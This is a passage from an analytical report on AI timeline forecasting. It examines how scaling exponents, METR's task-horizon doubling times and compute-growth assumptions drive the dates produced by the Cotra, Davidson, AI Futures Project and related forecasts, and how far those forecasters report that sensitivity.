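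The right-hand column also assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate after spending stops rising, which is wrong if gains depend on scale. In the comparison between Transformers and LSTMs, the gain grows as roughly the 0.39 power of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, this shows up as 1.9-fold algorithmic progress, but if it grows 1.49-fold, as less than 1.2-fold (own arithmetic). Models that multiply an independent algorithmic trend by physical compute, as Cotra's does, would leave out this second slowdown and give dates that are too early.

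## Do forecasts built on task-length trends avoid the problem?

Forecasters who extrapolate the length of task that AI systems can complete don't have to estimate how much compute a transformative system needs, so they don't need the scaling exponents behind that estimate. Their forecasts depend instead on how fast task length doubles, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gets doubling times from 89 to 196 days depending on where its data start. Forecasters still need scaling exponents to estimate what would happen if compute grew more slowly.

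### Measuring task length instead of estimating compute

Cotra had to guess the brain's computation and the horizon length, neither of which she could observe in an AI system. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures something more direct, a model's 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The paper cites Cotra's effective horizon length as a related idea, but hers is how much experience goes into one training data point.

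The team collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed professionals on most of them. A task's length t is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. They then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted

probability of success = σ((log h − log t) × b)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50% horizon. The other fitted number, b, sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

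A second fit is a straight line through log h plotted against release date. Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. The line gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. Horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

If h is today's horizon, H the horizon that the forecaster considers transformative and T the doubling time, then

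time until arrival = T × log2(H/h)

A forecast based on task length divides the distance to a target by the speed of progress, just as a compute-based forecast does. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from the o1 model's horizon of 39 minutes and ends at one month of working time, or 167 hours. That is about eight doublings, which take 4.8 years at 218 days each. If the doubling time were twice as long, the forecast date would be another 4.8 years later, but if o1's true horizon were half the measured one, it would be only 0.6 years later.

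### Three doubling times from one table

METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with 228 tasks. The next table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 16 hours to 2,000 hours (about a working year) at each of METR's three doubling times. This growth requires about seven doublings.

| Start of the data | Doubling time, days | Growth per year | Years from 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
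| 2019 | 196 | 3.6-fold | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 131 | 6.9-fold | 2.5 |
| 2024 | 89 | 17-fold | 1.7 |

*The last two columns are own arithmetic.*

The fastest and slowest forecasts differ by two years, and the forecaster has to choose between them with little evidence. Trends that start later include fewer models. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their own estimate for 2024 and 2025 because it used only seven frontier models.

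The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's old tasks and 131 days on its new ones, which changes the 2,000-hour forecast by about eight months (own arithmetic). Switching to the new tasks lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

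The way METR handles human completion times seems to matter much less for the slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis, allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3, which shifts a forecast by about five months at 131 days per doubling (own arithmetic). ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might bias the slope.

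A doubling may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used a flexible curve to relate human time to difficulty for AI, and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 and early 2025, so part of the fast growth since 2023 may reflect easy doublings. These can't explain all of the growth, because horizons kept growing quickly past 30 minutes.

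### Beyond sixteen hours

The forecast in the table starts where METR's measurements become unreliable. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest.

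In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work called for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful.

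That gap matters for forecasts because research consists partly of such work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the extrapolations with OpenAI's records of how its own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could handle at 80% reliability grew much more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. Four months of data from one company can't establish a long-run rate, but they suggest that a doubling time measured on automatically scored tasks may be too short for the tasks that determine when AI can take over research.

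Horizon trends can also underestimate progress. *Think Fast*, an earlier study of how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning, used data up to April 2026 and predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028. Within months, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. *Think Fast* had not expected 30 minutes until the end of the decade. The measure differs from METR's, but the forecasting method is much the same.

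### What if compute slows down?

A trend over time has no term for compute, so it can't tell a forecaster what happens when spending reaches a limit. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put compute back in. They assume that, with algorithms fixed, horizon grows as a power of training compute. Call that power η. They also assume that algorithms improve because developers spend more compute on experiments, with diminishing returns. If training and experimental compute grow together, then in the notation of the takeoff models

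growth of horizon = η × (1 + λr) × growth of compute

where λ is the exponent for parallel research and r the returns to research. If η, λ and r stay constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

The argument for a constant η is that OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons both grew at roughly constant rates from about 2018 to 2025, which under these assumptions can happen only if η is constant. METR's later table weakens this argument because the horizon doubling time falls from 196 days to 89 as the start date moves forward, which doesn't look like a constant rate.

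Whitfill and colleagues also tested the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same training methods at every size, so differences in horizon should come mainly from compute. They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. After they gave each combination of family and benchmark its own level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across all 30 data points. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models.

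They thought the flattening might have occurred because the Llama models all trained on the same text, regardless of size. To correct for this, they used the Chinchilla loss equation to calculate how much compute it would take to reach each model's loss with the best split between model size and data. The fit improved to 95%, with η at about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long (own arithmetic).

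This correction makes a trend forecast depend on the disputed loss exponents. If the Llama models each trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the corrected compute of the smallest model (8 billion parameters) and the largest (405 billion) differs by 1.9 orders of magnitude with DeepMind's rounded constants. With the replication's constants, it differs by 2.4, which would lower η for this family by about a fifth (own arithmetic).

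Such an error would hardly change the predicted dates. Whitfill and colleagues multiply future compute growth by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth, so they need η to stay constant but don't need to know its value. The value does affect their estimate of algorithmic progress, about 3.5-fold a year, which they get by dividing horizon growth by η and subtracting compute growth.

One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections for future compute, under which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month task horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because 80% horizons are shorter to begin with and more of the remaining doublings fall in the slow period.

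In a robustness check, Whitfill and colleagues let η fall as compute grows. This fitted the two model families slightly better, at 97%, and raised the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven. A curvature barely visible in the data therefore adds five years to the delay for a milestone just beyond the data. They treat the constant-η forecast as a lower bound on the delay if returns do diminish.

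All of this assumes that experimental compute limits algorithmic progress, which rules out AI systems that speed up research on a fixed stock of chips. Adding human researchers makes little difference, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%. But newer evidence suggests that AI may already be weakening the link with compute. After an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's research, METR reported in November 2026 that benchmark scores for the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI. These findings could still fit the equation if experimental compute grew faster over the same period.

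### The AI Futures Project's model

The best-known forecast built on METR's horizons comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its model predicts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Users enter the present doubling time, how much shorter or longer later doublings will be, and the horizon an automated coder needs. The model converts these into the effective compute required and simulates how quickly effective compute will grow, including AI's own contribution to research. Like forecasts based on the brain, this one uses a compute requirement, but it derives that requirement from extrapolated horizons.

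In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The update adopted METR's new tasks, added three recent models, and shortened the estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

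The doubling time seems to have mattered most. If the 80% horizon starts at an illustrative two hours and a year has 2,000 working hours, shortening a constant doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings a three-year horizon forward by about 17 months. Lowering the required horizon to one year then saves only about 6 more months (own arithmetic). The actual median moved by less than these two changes combined, about a year and a half, probably because in the model, later doublings are already shorter.

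### Exponential or faster?

The most disputed part of such forecasts is whether doublings will keep getting shorter. The next table starts from a 16-hour horizon and a first doubling of 131 days, then shortens each later doubling by a fixed percentage relative to the one before. All figures are this report's own calculations, and the percentages are illustrative.

| Each doubling shorter by | Years to 2,000 hours | Years to 200,000 hours | Years to an infinite horizon |
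|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5 | 4.9 | Never |
| 5% | 2.2 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

At 10%, the length of the horizon the forecaster requires hardly matters, because the trend reaches even an infinite horizon within four years. At 0%, requiring a horizon 100 times longer adds 2.4 years. The percentage plays much the same role as a scaling exponent does in a compute-based forecast.

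Kwa and colleagues give an argument for the faster curve. An AI that can do every task human experts can do, however long, has an infinite horizon. A pure exponential never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is ever built, the trend must have grown faster than an exponential at some point. The argument doesn't establish when that faster growth starts, so someone who expects it only in the 2040s can accept the argument and still use an exponential for the next ten years.

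The measurements up to March 2025 fit an exponential much better than the two alternatives METR tried, a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reported that METR had measured an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5. Another user called this strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, which reached four hours, nearly ten times GPT-5's horizon, by the end of that year.

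In METR's table from January 2026, doubling times shorten as the start date moves forward. A faster-than-exponential curve would produce this pattern, but so would a single speed-up around 2024. Kwa and colleagues suggest one possible cause, that developers began training models to carry out long sequences of actions. They note that this could be a one-time gain, in which case growth will slow again. If growth returns to the old rate, the time horizon will take 3.7 years to rise from 16 hours to 2,000 hours. If the 89-day doubling time instead keeps shortening, by 10% with each doubling, the same rise will take 1.3 years (own arithmetic).

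The forecasters have largely conceded the criticism. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) wrote that disagreement about the curve can lead to "vastly different predictions", and admitted that they didn't know which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to set the compute requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which they prefer, on how much AI speeds up programmers.

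The programming method extrapolates the speed-up minus one. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, this excess is 0.5. One doubling later it is 1, and they are twice as fast. The method avoids choosing a required horizon, but it still needs a doubling time, and the evidence for that covers a much shorter period than METR's.

### The November revision

By November, the group had moved its dates again. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, meaning AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They changed their forecast mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculate that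 AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate.

Three months earlier, even their most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They reran it and kept only the simulated histories that matched the new figure, which gave a median of February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the median moved later, because progress accelerates less steeply in histories that match both figures than in most of those that match the November figure. A simpler calculation, which extrapolates the recent rate of progress without further acceleration, gave July or September 2027.

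These dates depend heavily on an uncertain estimate of current progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's overall progress had sped up by a factor of about two, but said that anything from 1.3 to 3 wouldn't surprise it. AI accounts for only part of that speed-up. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He points out that when growth is exponential, small changes in acceleration can shift the date dramatically.

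## Do forecasters report how much depends on these exponents?

Forecasters only partly report how much their forecasts depend on these exponents. They usually name the evidence behind them, and most allow for a range of values, but they seldom rerun a forecast with a rival published value. Readers have done much of that rerunning instead. Davidson comes closest to telling readers by how many years each input shifts the forecast.

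A reader can put five questions to any of these forecasts:

1. Does the forecaster name the study or data behind the exponent?
2. Does the exponent have a distribution, or just a single value?
3. Has the forecaster rerun the forecast with rival published values?
4. When the exponent changes, does the coefficient change with it, as it would in a new fit?
5. Does the result appear beside the headline date?

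The fourth question is the easiest to overlook, and a forecaster who ignores it can overstate the effect by several orders of magnitude (OOMs).

### Two ways to measure sensitivity

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input and holds the others fixed. This is easy to do, but the result depends on the size of each change and leaves out interactions between inputs. In Cotra's formula, for example, raising the data exponent by 0.2 adds 0.5 OOMs to the compute requirement for a network of median size. For a network 100 times larger, the same change adds 0.9 OOMs because the extrapolation is longer (own arithmetic).

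A variance-based analysis changes all the inputs at once. The forecaster gives each input a distribution, draws thousands of combinations, and works out how much of the variance in the results comes from each input. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, an input that moves the result a third as far as another contributes only a ninth as much variance.

The next table does this for the short-horizon version of Cotra's forecast and for horizons spread evenly over all nine OOMs she considers. It holds network size at its median. All figures are this report's own calculations.

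| Input | Standard deviation of the requirement, OOMs | Share of variance, short horizons | Share of variance, all horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exponent | 0.5 | 8% | 3% |
| Data level at 10^12 parameters | 1.5 | 69% | 24% |
| Horizon length | 0.9 (short) or 2.6 (all) | 23% | 73% |

Including uncertainty about the brain's computation would reduce the exponent's share further. The table also shows that Cotra's uncertainty about the level of the data law mattered about nine times as much as her uncertainty about its slope, which she could have reported in one line.

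These shares describe what the forecaster is unsure about, which may differ from what the forecaster has got wrong. An input with a very narrow distribution gets a very small share, even if the true value lies far outside it.

### Five forecasts compared

| Forecast | Source named | Distribution | Rerun with rival values | Coefficient adjusted too | Effect shown with the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
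| Cotra, data exponent | Yes, evidence reviewed in Part 2 | Yes, Part 2 | By a reader, using Chinchilla's values | Yes, the line pivots at 10^12 parameters | Not for the exponent |
| Direct Approach, loss exponents | Yes, interactive model | Yes, interactive model | By Convergence Analysis | Apparently not | No |
| Davidson, returns to research | Yes, full report | Yes, in 10,000 simulations | Partly, with a low and a high value | Not in the ranking of inputs | Partly, in the summary and full report |
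| AI Futures model, doubling times | Yes, METR's data, in the April 2026 update | Yes, in simulations | Partly, with two other methods in the August 2026 update | Partly, in the November 2026 rerun | Partly, the updates explain what moved the date |
| Whitfill and colleagues, compute and task length | Yes, Section 3 | No | Partly, with a different curve in Appendix F | Yes, Appendix F | No, the abstract gives single figures |

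Cotra did more than most forecasters to show how much depends on these exponents. She gave distributions for both the exponent and the coefficient, and published the notebook that combines them. She also published a template spreadsheet for the dates and best-guess, conservative and aggressive versions of her forecast. Because all of this was public, a reader could rebuild part of the model and try Chinchilla's numbers. Cotra could not have tested them at the time, since Chinchilla came out two years after her report.

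The Direct Approach also gives a range for its exponents, but Epoch AI appears to draw them independently of the coefficients. A variance-based analysis of its simulation would therefore overstate the variance due to the exponents by a factor of at least nine (own arithmetic). The interactive model's controls left the scaling law fixed, so users could not have discovered this by adjusting them.

Davidson ranked his inputs by importance, gave alternative dates for different values of several inputs, and released a version of the model that anyone could run. The ranking varies one input at a time, which is awkward for λ and r because the historical data determine only their product. Because the code was public, a critic could find the FLOP gap's side effect on the easiest tasks, which the ranking alone does not show.

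The AI Futures Project used a different method to adjust its inputs together. Its November rerun discarded combinations that could not have produced the measured speed-up in AI research. This resembles a new fit, although a single uncertain measurement accounted for most of the adjustment.

The appendix to the compute-slowdown paper has the clearest example of a joint adjustment. Whitfill and colleagues let the effect of compute on task length weaken as compute grows, then re-estimated how much algorithms gain from experiments so that the model still matched OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025. If they had weakened only the first effect, the model would have stopped fitting the past and its forecast would have meant little.

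That check added five years to the delay for a one-week task horizon, but the abstract doesn't mention the check or give a range. The paper does give an interval for its estimate of algorithmic progress, about 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year (converted here from logarithms). That interval is little help in judging the risk that matters to the date, which is that horizon growth could slow relative to compute growth.

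### What readers found when they changed the inputs

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model depended mainly on one assumption, that computers would keep getting cheaper. To show this, he changed the hardware forecast and recorded the resulting chance of transformative AI by 2100.

| Improvement in hardware price-performance | Chance of transformative AI by 2100 |
|---|---|
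| None | 34% |
| About 860-fold | 52% |
| About 86,000-fold | 66% |
| About 8.6 million-fold, Cotra's forecast | 78% |

Dan Luu, another blogger, quoted these figures as evidence that the model gave nonsensical results. He had misread the 34% as the result for a 144-fold improvement, so it looked as if a further sixfold improvement added 18 percentage points, while the next 10,000-fold added only 26. Luu corrected his post after a commenter, who disclosed that he was married to Cotra, pointed out that the 34% was for no improvement. Read correctly, the figures rise by six or seven points for each OOM of hardware progress (own arithmetic), as one would expect from a forecast that spreads its probability over some 20 OOMs.

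The commenter also rejected the claim that hardware progress drove the whole estimate. He argued that it takes seven orders of magnitude to move the chance from 34% to 78%, and that the chances for the next 10 or 20 years move much less. He thought the shape of the forecast came mostly from the wide range of horizon lengths, which puts roughly 5% of the probability on each order of magnitude of compute.

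Averaged over Cotra's anchors, raising the data exponent to 1 adds about 0.3 OOMs to the compute requirement, and also correcting the data level brings the total increase to 1.8 OOMs. At 5 percentage points per OOM, changing the exponent alone lowers the chance of transformative AI by a given date by about 1.5 percentage points, and both changes together lower it by about 9 (own arithmetic).

Other readers objected that some inputs had no distribution. According to Astral Codex Ten, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for the halving time of compute prices and for algorithmic efficiency. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* made the same objection and extended it to spending. Cotra's compute requirement runs from about 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP, but her forecast of when anyone could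 afford it treats all three trends as known. She had warned that these numbers were "much more tentative and unstable" than her distributions for the requirement, and urged readers to replace them.

The two critics wanted to correct the forecast in different directions. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data than Cotra, expected faster algorithmic progress. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* argued that hardware would improve more slowly than she assumed, with compute prices halving every three to four years or longer instead of every two and a half. It concluded that the forecast should be later and more uncertain. One commenter pointed out in reply that extra uncertainty also raises the chance of an early date, and should make readers take 2030 more seriously. Effective compute has since grown much faster than Cotra expected, which supports the reply more than the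 proposed delay.

### Should a forecaster average the anchors?

David Roodman, who reviewed a draft of Cotra's report in April 2020, had a more basic objection. Her anchors contradict one another, and she combines them by taking a weighted average of their distributions. In his view, they are all measurements of the same quantity, the compute that a transformative model needs. The standard way to combine several uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their distributions, which favours values that are possible under all of them.

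Suppose one anchor gives an estimate of 10^31 FLOP and another gives 10^37, each with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Averaging the two distributions gives two humps, one at each estimate. Multiplying them gives a single hump at 10^34 with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, although each anchor alone makes 10^34 very unlikely (own arithmetic). Roodman wanted Cotra to explain how the anchors could be reconciled, not to multiply them mechanically. He preferred a single framework with two levels of training, in which training a network resembles an animal's learning during its life and searching for a good design resembles evolution.

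Several readers replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses about what the first transformative system will be like. That system can't require both short and long horizons, so the product of the two distributions describes a system that neither hypothesis predicts. If the anchors are alternatives, a weighted average is the right way to combine them.

The reply seems right for the three neural network anchors, which differ mainly in horizon length. It is less clearly right for the evolution anchor, which Cotra's readers often treat as a generous upper limit. The choice between a weighted average and Roodman's approach also changes how much the data exponent matters. In a weighted average, an anchor that does not use the exponent keeps its own dates even if the others change. Roodman's approach combines all the anchors into one estimate, so moving one of two equally precise anchors by 0.5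 OOMs moves the combined estimate by 0.25 OOMs (own arithmetic).

### Would a formal analysis have found the mistake?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in February 2026 that Cotra did a sensitivity analysis "at least in spirit". She discussed which inputs mattered and gave readers tools to change them. Her model still gave less than a 10% chance of a date as early as the median forecast when Alexander wrote. He suggested that if she had modeled price trends and algorithmic progress as distributions, she could have identified them as crucial through a formal analysis. He thought nostalgebraist had noticed the problem informally, because nostalgebraist mentioned the thin evidence for algorithmic progress almost as an aside.

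The condition in Alexander's argument matters because an input with a single value has no variance, so its share is exactly zero. Cotra's method gave each anchor one halving time for algorithmic efficiency, between 2 and 3.5 years, and one limit on the total gain. A formal analysis of her model as published would therefore have directed attention to horizon length and the brain, and away from algorithmic progress.

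Suppose she had instead given yearly growth in effective compute an uncertainty of a factor of 1.5 (one standard deviation). For a requirement eight OOMs away, with the uncertainty from the short-horizon example above, the growth rate would account for about three quarters of the variance in the logarithm of the waiting time. For a requirement twelve OOMs away, with a standard deviation of five OOMs, it would account for about half (own arithmetic, with illustrative values). In either case, growth would have been among the inputs most worth studying.

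But a distribution has to be based on evidence, and the fastest trend Cotra cited amounts to about 1.9-fold algorithmic progress a year, while the later estimate that Alexander uses is threefold. With her other growth rates unchanged, eight OOMs take about 20 years at her own value for algorithmic progress, 14 at the fastest trend she cited, and 10 or 11 at the threefold rate (own arithmetic). A range based on the evidence she listed would have shown that this input matters, but covered only about three fifths of the eventual error.

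She could have discovered that the input mattered without a distribution, by doubling the rate in the spreadsheet, just as nostalgebraist needed only a few different hardware forecasts. Choosing which values to try is harder, but several teams have now published rival fits for the scaling exponents, and those are good values to use.

An analysis of this kind can't test an input that the model leaves out. Alexander notes that Cotra and Davidson ignored the growing length of training runs, which Epoch AI's later data include. Cotra also had no parameter for the computation a model does while answering a question, which developers began to increase around 2024. Alexander thinks the effect was too small to explain her error. A critic argued in a published rebuttal of his essay that this change accounts for much of the recent acceleration and altered the trend Cotra relied on. One reader of the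 rebuttal sided with Cotra, arguing that computation at answer time soon costs more than hiring a person and so can't replace many orders of magnitude of training compute.

In the rebuttal, the critic mainly disputed Alexander's partial defence of the anchors. Alexander had said that the highest and lowest anchors cancel, perhaps because the method was working as intended and perhaps by luck. The critic answered that this cancellation gives no reason to trust the remaining anchors. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems have little to do with how people evolved. The critic argued that if the process for choosing anchors allowed that one, readers should doubt the others as well.

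The critic acknowledged that rough estimates often work. If an estimate multiplies five factors, each wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about five. An error in an exponent is different because its effect grows with the distance of the extrapolation.

### Could a forecaster tune the inputs to a preferred date?

A model with many uncertain inputs can give almost any date, so some readers suspect that forecasters choose the date first. One commenter on Alexander's essay suggested that if Cotra had used a better figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the conclusion respectable. The commenter was describing social pressure and motivated reasoning, not deliberate deception.

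Alexander replied that looking into the details had made him believe this less. He said that Cotra had used the only directly relevant study of algorithmic progress available, which left her little room to choose, and that most of her other inputs had turned out roughly right. The commenter answered that her 2022 update made about five changes to the argument, all of which shortened her timeline and none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. The commenter took this to show that a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date from the start.

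Kokotajlo recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each input to what he thought was right, and ending with a median of about 2030. A critic asked why he didn't admit that the intuition came first, if the same method could give 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuitions, but he agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions and that his own still played a central part.

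Outsiders can't determine which came first, but they can check how far each input can move the date. At Cotra's faster growth rate, choosing among the published data exponents for language moves her short-horizon date by roughly five years, while choosing among her plausible horizon lengths moves the date by 23 years (own arithmetic). Someone who wanted a particular date could therefore reach it much more easily by changing the horizon length than by choosing a different published exponent. In the Direct Approach, the required length of text and the judge's slowdown leave similar room to adjust the date.

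### Bounds instead of dates

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, the funder where Cotra wrote her report, defended it on different grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepted most of the criticisms he had heard. The forecast assumes that developers will build transformative AI through one enormous run of trial and error, and that computation is the only serious obstacle. He considered both assumptions unlikely. He contrasted the report with climate models, which are meant to include every major influence on temperature, and said that Cotra's model leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter.

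He argued that the model can rule out extreme views. Cotra projects that by 2060 developers will be able to afford almost any training run one could reasonably ask for, including runs for networks ten times the size of a brain. They will also have had 40 years to remove the other obstacles, so it would be at least mildly surprising if transformative AI had not arrived by then.

| Year | Karnofsky's chance of transformative AI | Range he could sympathise with |
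|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% |

The figures come from judgement as much as from the model. Karnofsky says mild surprise would normally mean a probability of 60% to 65%, but that he lowered it to 50% because he thinks people who predict something so dramatic carry a burden of proof.

Karnofsky's bounds are easily wide enough to hold if the exponent changes. His range for 2060 spans 50 percentage points, while the full Chinchilla correction lowers Cotra's probabilities by about nine. His reasoning is slightly more sensitive to the exponent than his probabilities are. He expects compute to be abundant by 2060, but adding 2.6 OOMs to the largest neural network runs would postpone that to about 2071 at Cotra's slower growth rate (own arithmetic).

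The bounds could also be wrong if growth is faster than assumed. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%. By 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, serious forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so some respectable forecasters are now outside his range. They may be wrong, but setting a bound requires good estimates of growth as much as predicting a date does. Karnofsky said the estimates for efficiency and spending were very simple and could be much improved, though he didn't expect better ones to change the picture radically.

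### Reporting across the field

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for forecasting human-level AI. It finds that compute-based models are extremely sensitive to their inputs and that nobody has systematically replicated Cotra's or Davidson's. It rates trends in compute as a highly robust signal, the continuation of scaling laws as a medium one, and specific dates as a weak one. These ratings reflect how consistent and independent each kind of evidence is, not how accurately it predicts a date.

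The review recommends that independent teams challenge the main assumptions, publish transparent sensitivity analyses, and compare predictions with events as they happen. It cites climate modelling and macroeconomics as fields where competing groups build their own models and test one another's. AI forecasting has few independent models and few people to build them. The review also recommends that these teams be independent of the companies whose progress they forecast.

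Large language models drafted most of the review, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised the text. Some of its claims are less precise than its recommendations. The review gives no calculation to support its claim that modest changes in estimates of biological efficiency can move Cotra's forecast by decades. At her slower growth rate, an estimate of the brain's computation would have to be wrong by nearly three orders of magnitude to move a neural network anchor by 20 years (own calculation). That isn't a modest change, although experts' estimates do differ by that much.

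Sarma and colleagues also say that the rate and ceiling of research automation dominate the results of Davidson's model. Davidson himself ranks the compute requirement first and the FLOP gap second. The two accounts partly agree, because the FLOP gap affects how quickly AI takes over research. Readers can compare them only because Davidson published his ranking.

Independent checking has not been systematic, as the review says, but there has been more of it than the review suggests. Besiroglu and colleagues found the error in DeepMind's fit, Convergence Analysis put the corrected constants into Epoch's code, Crox replaced Davidson's growth rates with measured ones, and a critic rewrote part of Davidson's program. Each of these checks covered only one step of a forecast. Nobody has published an analysis that carries the uncertainty in the training runs through the fitted exponents and the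 growth rates to a distribution of dates.
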